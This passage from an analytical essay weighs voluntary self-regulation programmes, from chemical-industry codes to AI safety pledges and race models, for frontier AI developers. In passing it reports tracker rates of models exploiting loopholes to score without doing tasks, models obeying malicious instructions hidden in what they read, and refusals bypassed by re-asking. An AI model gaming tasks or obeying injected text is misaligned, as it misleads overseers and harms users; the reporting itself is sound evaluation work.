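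King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt the programme. Together they produced most of the industry's output, so the programme attracted large firms. Olson's theory can explain this, because a company like DuPont has a very large stake in the industry's reputation.

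The programme also had a selective incentive on paper, because companies had to accept the safety codes to belong to the trade association. The association hardly used this incentive, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and a company could meet the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. The programme did not require outside checks, and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

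King and Lenox found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members did. A simple before-and-after comparison would have hidden this, because the whole industry was getting cleaner. Lenox attributed that mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that membership made large companies much cleaner, though it doesn't prove that joining slowed anyone down, since members may have had older plants or harder problems to fix.

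One explanation is that the programme became what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". If outsiders can't tell members apart, a heavy polluter gets the same credit as a careful company, so joining appeals most to companies with something to hide. The industry later replaced the original codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that successful programmes usually combine outside checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The nuclear industry's system had both an inspector and a regulator.

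Outside checks may help even when the penalties are weak. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment, and an independent auditor has to certify that a site meets it. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution. They found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others, even after they accounted for facilities' past emissions and legal compliance and tried to correct for selection.

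That correction depends on a statistical model of why facilities sign up, so it is less convincing than an experiment. Larger sites are generally more likely to seek certification, probably because they can spread the cost of an audit over more output. But the study mainly compares certified facilities with uncertified ones, so it doesn't establish whether certification changes large companies more than small ones.

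### Large polluters joined the 33/50 programme

The clearest evidence on firm size comes from the 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. Participants got public recognition and a chance of an award. They faced no legal penalty for breaking their promises, and the EPA said it wouldn't be more lenient with them when enforcing other rules.

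Arora and Cason (1995) found in *An Experiment in Voluntary Environmental Regulation* that large firms with substantial toxic releases were the most likely to join the EPA's voluntary programme. Their Resources article, *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, reports that 1,100 of the more than 7,000 firms in the sample took part, and that firms with more employees were more likely to join, other factors being equal. At one point, 60 percent of the 555 large polluters that the EPA invited first had joined, compared with less than 15 percent of the roughly 6,000 firms it invited later. But the EPA worked much harder to recruit the first group, which may also explain some of the difference.

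This is the opposite of what the argument about smaller firms predicts. A good reputation seems to be worth more to a company with more customers and shareholders to impress, and a company can't easily give itself public recognition. In terms of the invented example, the benefit may have grown faster with size than the cost did.

Two other findings are less encouraging for AI. Companies that polluted heavily relative to their sales were sometimes less likely to join, because changing their production would have cost them more. Nordhaus's simulations produced a similar result for South Africa. Firms in industries with many competitors were more likely to join than firms in concentrated ones, although the sample was small. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so they may feel less need to compete for a good reputation.

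It is harder to tell whether joining changed what companies did. Between 1988 and 1990, before the programme began, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 16 percent while releases of other reported chemicals fell by 24 percent. Over the following year, releases of the 17 fell by 21 percent and releases of the others by 8 percent. Companies had evidently begun to concentrate on reducing the chemicals the EPA had chosen.

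But companies that hadn't joined also cut those chemicals faster. Resources suggests that the programme helped them too, by making cleaner substitutes easier to get. Another possible reason is that Congress had tightened the rules on many of the same chemicals in 1990. The EPA's headline result, a cut of more than 40 percent by 1992, also includes two years of cuts made before any company was invited to join. The programme may have reduced pollution without changing what members did much more than what non-members did.

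### Who signed the EU Code

AI developers have been invited to join several similar programmes. The European Union's code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. It isn't legally binding, but a company can follow it to demonstrate compliance until European standards are ready, in August 2027 or later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records which of nine developers signed the code. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade the developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. In the table, a score of 4.0 equals an A and 1.0 equals a D.

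| Developer | Safety score | EU Code | Seoul commitments | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Declined | Signed | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | No public position | Signed | No |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | No public position | Not signed | No |
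| xAI | 0.65 | Safety and security chapter only | Signed | Yes |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | No public position | Not signed | No |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | Signed | Signed | No |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but rejected the rest of the Code, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Both companies still have to obey the Act, and they can prove compliance in other ways.

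Signing was therefore fairly cheap, since a developer that sells in Europe has to meet the Act's requirements anyway and pays only for whatever the Code adds. Signing also gives it a simpler way to satisfy the regulator. Meta can afford to build its own case for compliance, so it needs this help less than a start-up does, which fits the argument about outside options. But Google is just as rich and signed, so wealth alone doesn't explain Meta's decision not to sign.

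Signing the Code can be weak evidence of a developer's safety. Mistral, one of the smaller developers, signed the whole Code, yet it came last in the Index and hadn't published a safety framework, though it may have a private one. The European Commission couldn't fine developers under these rules until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the Code may have had more effect since then.

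### What became of the Seoul commitments

Seven of the nine developers also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set.

The leading developers kept the first promise much better than the smaller signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai did not. Anthropic and Meta also told the Future of Life Institute that they had put most of theirs into practice, though that is their own assessment. The commitments carried no reward beyond good publicity, so size seems to have made companies more likely to comply, at least when it came to publishing a framework.

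California's SB 53 may explain some of this, since it now requires large developers to publish such a framework. It can't explain all of it, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the law and the Seoul summit. Because of the law, a framework published in 2026 is weak evidence that a company would have volunteered to publish one.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned the second promise, to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous limit. Some now make stricter safeguards depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the companies retreated as their models were becoming more powerful, which is when a promise to pause would start to limit what they could do.

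xAI's framework has a related weakness. It sets limits for dangerous capabilities, but the institute found no procedure linking a breach of those limits to a decision about release. A company with a framework like that can cross its own limit and carry on without breaking a rule.

None of this shows that small developers would have kept the promise to pause. Mistral and Z.ai had no published limits to weaken, and if their models were further from the frontier, they had less reason to pause. The Seoul commitments also gave companies no benefit that a government could withdraw if they broke them, so we can't infer from them how leaders would respond to a larger reward.

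### Whether leading developers already do more

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all leading developers, have the three highest scores in the Index. They have more detailed safety frameworks than most of the others and work with outside testers. Before the White House accord of September 2026, no programme rewarded them specifically for doing so. This suggests that leaders may not need a reward to be more careful than their followers, but it does not prove it.

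However, the scores don't follow wealth or size very closely. Meta and Alibaba are much richer than Anthropic was when it built its safety programme, but both scored far lower. xAI, which owns most of its computing power, received a failing grade. Nine companies are also too few to separate the effect of size from that of nationality. Three of the lower-scoring developers are Chinese, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

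Five of the Index's ten indicators for information sharing give credit for voluntary steps, such as signing the EU Code or answering the institute's own survey. Four of the nine developers, including xAI and Mistral, didn't answer the survey. Anyone who uses the Index to test whether firms that join voluntary programmes behave better has to remove these indicators first, or the result will be partly true by definition.

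Independent tests of the models avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. The start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures, among other things, how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases and two Anthropic models in 4.1 percent. The rate was 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. An Nvidia model did worst, following them 94.3 percent of the time, although Nvidia is one of the world's richest companies.

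Business customers may already pay for these differences in product quality, so a low score for cheating doesn't mean that a developer would delay a release.

The Index is meant to work as an incentive. Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" by making companies easy to compare. There is a precedent in the first public reports of toxic releases. In 1987 they showed that the chemical company Monsanto was one of the largest polluters in the United States, and it promised to cut its toxic air releases by 90 percent within about five years. But companies had to file those reports by law, and the reports listed pounds of chemicals, which are harder to dispute than grades based on published policies.

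So far the pressure has had no obvious effect on the companies' ranking. Between the previous edition and the summer of 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. We can't tell whether the Index caused Meta's improvement, because there is no similar group of ungraded developers to compare Meta with. The Index didn't stop the leaders from weakening their promises to pause.

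### Joining a cheap standard and accepting a costly one

Fewer developers tend to take the more expensive safety steps. Of the nine in the Index, seven signed the Seoul commitments and five published a safety framework. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. None had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much the model would help people do something dangerous, such as build a weapon. By mid-2026, the four leaders that had promised to pause on their own had all backed away from that promise.

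Expense doesn't fully explain this pattern. A policy to protect whistleblowers costs very little, yet only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one. A company may avoid such a policy because it helps employees expose problems, so its concern could be losing control rather than spending money. The leaders also haven't refused every costly step since the summer. Anthropic, for example, postponed a training run.

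The White House accord of September 2026 is a cheap standard by this measure. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document, which has four requirements:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that reviews the findings and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

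The accord has no penalties, and no agency supervises it, as National Law Review explains. It doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor, require companies to publish audit results, or specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds something serious. The signatories' most valuable gain was probably the administration's goodwill.

Several of them already had much of what the accord requires. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, had promised weeks earlier to bring in outside evaluators. The accord also doesn't require a delay, so the leader in the invented example would probably sign it for a modest reward.

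The White House brought together leading companies, so the list of signatories can't show whether large or small developers are more willing to join. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the controls don't appear to apply to the rest of the industry. Some critics think the accord would protect those leading companies from competition if it became law, but at present a smaller developer loses nothing by ignoring it.

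Little seems to have happened under the accord for two months. Then, on 3 December, the signatories met officials and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and its board committee "will aim to" have met. These dates make the accord easier to check than Responsible Care was, at least if the companies announce what they have done.

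King's two conditions for a successful programme are only partly met. The accord calls for outside auditors, but the companies choose and pay them. The threat of regulation is also uncertain. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a federal task force will deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October. But President Trump has said he prefers "self-policing". A signatory could meet every deadline in the accord and still release its next model on schedule after a worrying audit.

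## Whether restraint among smaller developers restrains the leaders

Rewards that mostly bind smaller developers could still reduce risk. They might make those firms' own models less dangerous and give leading developers less reason to hurry. How much the rewards help depends on which developers cause the danger and whom the leaders are racing.

### Where the danger comes from

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a common good don't always simply add up. A flood wall protects a town only as well as its lowest section, so the household that builds least determines how safe everyone is. If several laboratories are looking for a vaccine, the town needs only the best one. Economists call these weakest-link and best-shot goods. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is what contributor *i* puts in, the protection *S* that everyone gets is

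$$S_{\text{weakest link}} = \min(s_1,\dots,s_n), \qquad S_{\text{best shot}} = \max(s_1,\dots,s_n)$$

Cornes (2007) treats these as the two ends of a range that also includes milder "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods.

Protection against the misuse of widely available models is close to a weakest-link good, meaning one that depends entirely on whoever contributes least. Suppose five developers can each publish a model that helps amateurs break into computer networks, and four hold theirs back for six months. Attackers will use the fifth developer's model. The other four may still have prevented some misuse if their models were better or easier to use, so protection is probably a weaker-link good, where the other contributions also count but count less. Even so, a reward that binds most developers but not all prevents much less than most of the misuse.

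*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. This makes sense because anyone who contributes less to a weakest-link good may lower their own protection too. But a developer has little reason to hold back a model if it expects someone else to publish one just as dangerous. Oliver concluded that penalties work better than rewards when everyone must cooperate, so rewards seem poorly suited to preventing misuse.

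Other dangers, such as an AI escaping its developer's control, appear first in the most capable systems. Protection against them depends on how careful the most capable developer is. If several developers are close to the frontier, an accident at any of them might be enough to cause harm, so protection is a weakest-link good within the leading group. Restraint by a firm outside that group doesn't directly reduce the danger, since greater care at Mistral, for example, doesn't make OpenAI's latest model safer.

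A small firm can still help with safety research, which is closer to a best-shot good. If it publishes a better way to detect deception in models, the leaders can use it. But a reward for that kind of work, like Arbel's research credit, doesn't require anyone to delay a model.

### How far open-weight models trail

Misuse is hardest to prevent with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and got around the refusals by asking again a few times.

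Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The estimate uses an index that combines many capability tests, on which the gap averaged 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

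AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking skills. AISI ran 70 short tasks and several long simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

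| Estimate | Capability | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Before 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | From January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which compares GLM-5.3 with older closed models. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the lag on cyber tasks hasn't necessarily grown since July. The general estimates may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap if the companies hosting open models run them badly.

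The direct benefit of restraint by smaller developers is time. AISI describes the lag as a chance for defenders to prepare before anyone can get the same capability without safeguards. If every open-weight developer waited one more month, defenders would have about five months instead of four. That would be useful, but it would be hard to get every developer to wait.

Most of the developers that would have to wait are Chinese. In Epoch's data, the highest-scoring open-weight models of early 2026 came from Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, scored about 11 points lower than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. AISI and its US counterpart found that Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but still far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's safeguards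 didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

Moonshot would gain little from an American tax credit, a Californian liability shield or a Pentagon contract. European rules could matter more if it wants European customers, and a condition on access to foreign chips or data centres might matter most. American schemes may also have gaps at home. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, published by The Next Web, reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks doesn't seem to cover open models so far.

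Among smaller developers, these rewards can reach only Western ones such as Mistral and Cohere. If they held back while Moonshot and Z.ai didn't, attackers would lose very little, and some ordinary customers might switch to models with weaker safeguards.

### A model of a race to build AI

Smaller developers' restraint could still help indirectly if leaders cut corners because they fear being overtaken. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) gives the best-known model of this fear.

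In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

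The result depends on what the teams know. If none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level:

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n} \quad \text{if } \mu < e\,n, \text{ and otherwise } s = 1$$

When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team has a smaller chance of winning, so it loses less by making its own AI riskier.

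If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Call it Δ. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore overtakes when

$$s - \Delta > s(1-e), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader takes as much care as it can without provoking this, so it sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if the gap is larger than *e*.

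Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and *e* is 0.5. The gap between the top two is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the runner-up slows down and reaches only 0.6, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. But if the third team slows down or gives up, the leader keeps its safety level at 0.4.

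The number of teams still matters on average in this version. With *μ* and *e* equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five, because the top two are likely to be closer together when there are more teams. That is a reason to prefer fewer serious competitors, but it doesn't imply that the leader would become more careful without a team that everyone knows is far behind.

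In another version of the model, where each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters enough. This is because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. So "fewer developers means less risk" is not a general result of the model.

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include rewards, but one is easy to add. Suppose the runner-up receives a payment worth *r* during the race as long as it doesn't cut its safety to overtake. The leader can then raise its safety to (Δ + *r*)/*e*, so paying the runner-up makes the leader more careful. But the effect is small when the payment is small relative to the value of winning. If the runner-up values winning at $1 trillion, a benefit worth $200 million gives an *r* of 0.0002, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.4004.

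### Whom the leaders are racing

The runner-up in the real race is probably another leading developer. In Epoch's data for early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. Kimi K2.6 scored 152. The margins of error for all five overlap, and newer models have since replaced these. Still, in these figures the leader's nearest competitors were large American companies, not the smaller firms that rewards are supposed to bind.

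Test scores don't show which competitors a company's managers worry about. A leader might worry about a start-up with a new method, or about cheap open-weight models that take its customers. But the worry about open-weight models is mostly about prices, and it isn't obvious why slowing a small competitor would persuade the leader to delay its best model.

A developer with a larger lead might also speed up. In the race model it never does, because only winning matters and the leader is already going to win. Real developers, however, earn money sooner if they finish sooner.

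### How much the prize makes leaders race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November, models developers that choose their own speed. Each lab divides its computing power among research that makes its models more capable, safety research and serving customers. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. But faster research adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's business, and each lab considers only its own share of that loss.

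The main example has three equal labs that each put half their computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. They take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are judgments rather than estimates from data. If a common rule set one research share for all three labs to maximise their joint profit, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

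Let *V* be how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. In Gan's model, racing labs speed up until

$$V = N r + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is 0.75 percent a month and the second is 7.5 percent. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule the labs would accept it for a cut of just 0.25 points, because they count the whole hazard and none of them gains on the others.

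In this model, removing the prize means awarding it by lottery, so speed no longer helps. The labs would then put 0.33 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. That closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule.

The prize looks much less important if each lab already counts all of the hazard from its own research. The chance of catastrophe would then fall to 33 percent with the prize still in place, and removing the prize would close only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The prize and the ignored hazard multiply each other's effects, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard responds three times as strongly to any gain from speed.

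| Share of the gap that removing the prize closes | 75 percent chance of catastrophe when racing | 25 percent chance of catastrophe when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Prize removed first | 91 percent | 69 percent |
| Prize removed second | 39 percent | 20 percent |
| Average | 65 percent | 44 percent |

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Gan chose *κ* so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so the prize accounts for whatever the other causes don't. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the labs would race at least as fast as assumed even without a prize. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, though their questions weren't about a race this fast.

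### What the model implies for restraint by others

Gan also works out what happens if one lab nearly stops its capability research. The other two reduce theirs, but only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, a reduction about 27 percent as large as the common rule would achieve. Restraint by one developer can therefore restrain the others to some extent, at least when that developer is their equal and holds back almost completely.

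Milder restraint by one lab could make the others speed up. When the race is nearly equal, this happens if the prize is worth less than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it, where *N* is the number of labs. The threshold is three times for three labs and fifteen times for five. When one of three labs falls back, the other two are closer to an even two-way contest, in which a month's head start changes the odds most. If the prize is modest, this effect outweighs all the others. In the main example, the prize is worth exactly three times what each lab would be worth without it, so a small act of restraint neither speeds up the others nor slows them down.

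A smaller developer's restraint influences the leaders much less than an equal lab's would. Gan doesn't cover this case, but we can apply the paper's formulas to it. Suppose two equal leaders are on course to arrive two years before a third developer, which has about an 8 percent chance of winning the prize. If the third developer slows down by another year, its chance falls to 3 percent and each leader's rises from 46 to 48 percent. The leaders' gain from arriving a month earlier shrinks by only about 2 percent, so they have almost as much reason to hurry as before.

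Audits don't change that gain either, so in the model the White House accord doesn't slow the race. Audits can still reduce risk if they make labs do more safety research. When every lab has to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. The labs use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

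If audits instead made each hour of safety research more useful, the labs would again lose part of the benefit by racing faster, between 26 and 34 percent in Gan's calculations. Of the paper's results, this is the closest to a leader using its slack to go faster. But most of the benefit remains, and a drop of 21 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe would be a very good result for a policy that doesn't slow anyone down.

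The model doesn't measure how well auditors would perform, and it includes no auditor who can block a release. It also fixes each lab's research share for the whole period, so a lab can't slow down when it sees that it is ahead, which is the behaviour that would link restraint by followers to restraint by leaders.

Another of Gan's results conflicts with the worry about misuse. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each lab's research would add to the hazard at all of them. Real open-weight releases come late, leave much of the research private, and give attackers the model. Openness might therefore weaken the race between leaders while making the weakest-link problem worse.

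### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's policy links its restraint to its lead over competitors. In earlier versions, the company committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

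Three commitments in the new policy depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
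| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety overall, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when it would lose the most by holding back. Similarly, the leader in the race model has less room to be careful as the gap narrows. Anthropic still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

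Supporters and critics disagree about how much Anthropic's policy changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the new version, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The author accepts that Anthropic had let people think it was committing to a unilateral pause. A commenter replied that going from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a "massive" change. The commenter has the better argument about what outsiders could expect, because warning that a promise may change limits it much less than making it depend on what others do.

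Under the first commitment, restraint by followers can directly restrain a leader. Suppose Anthropic is ahead, its closest competitor is five months behind, and Anthropic regards anything over three months as a significant lead. It could wait two months for better safeguards. If the competitor slowed down by a month, Anthropic could wait three. But if OpenAI were only one month behind, Anthropic would have no significant lead, however long Mistral waited.

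The second commitment makes Anthropic's restraint a weakest-link good, because one careless competitor with a comparable model would release Anthropic from its promise. That competitor could be a smaller company, but only if it had nearly caught up. Anthropic doesn't seem to expect most small developers to get that close, since it wants regulators to try to spare them unnecessary compliance work.

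The policy sets a minimum, and Anthropic can do more, as it did when it postponed its November training run.

Smaller developers would matter much more if the leaders agreed to pause together. Each leader's closest competitor would then be the best developer outside the agreement. Suppose the leaders paused for six months and open-weight developers four months behind kept going. The followers would catch up after about four months, if they could keep their pace without new models from the leaders to learn from, and the leaders would then have a strong reason to restart. Slowing the followers by two months would let the leaders finish the pause. On current evidence, those followers would be companies like Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which most American and European rewards don't reach.
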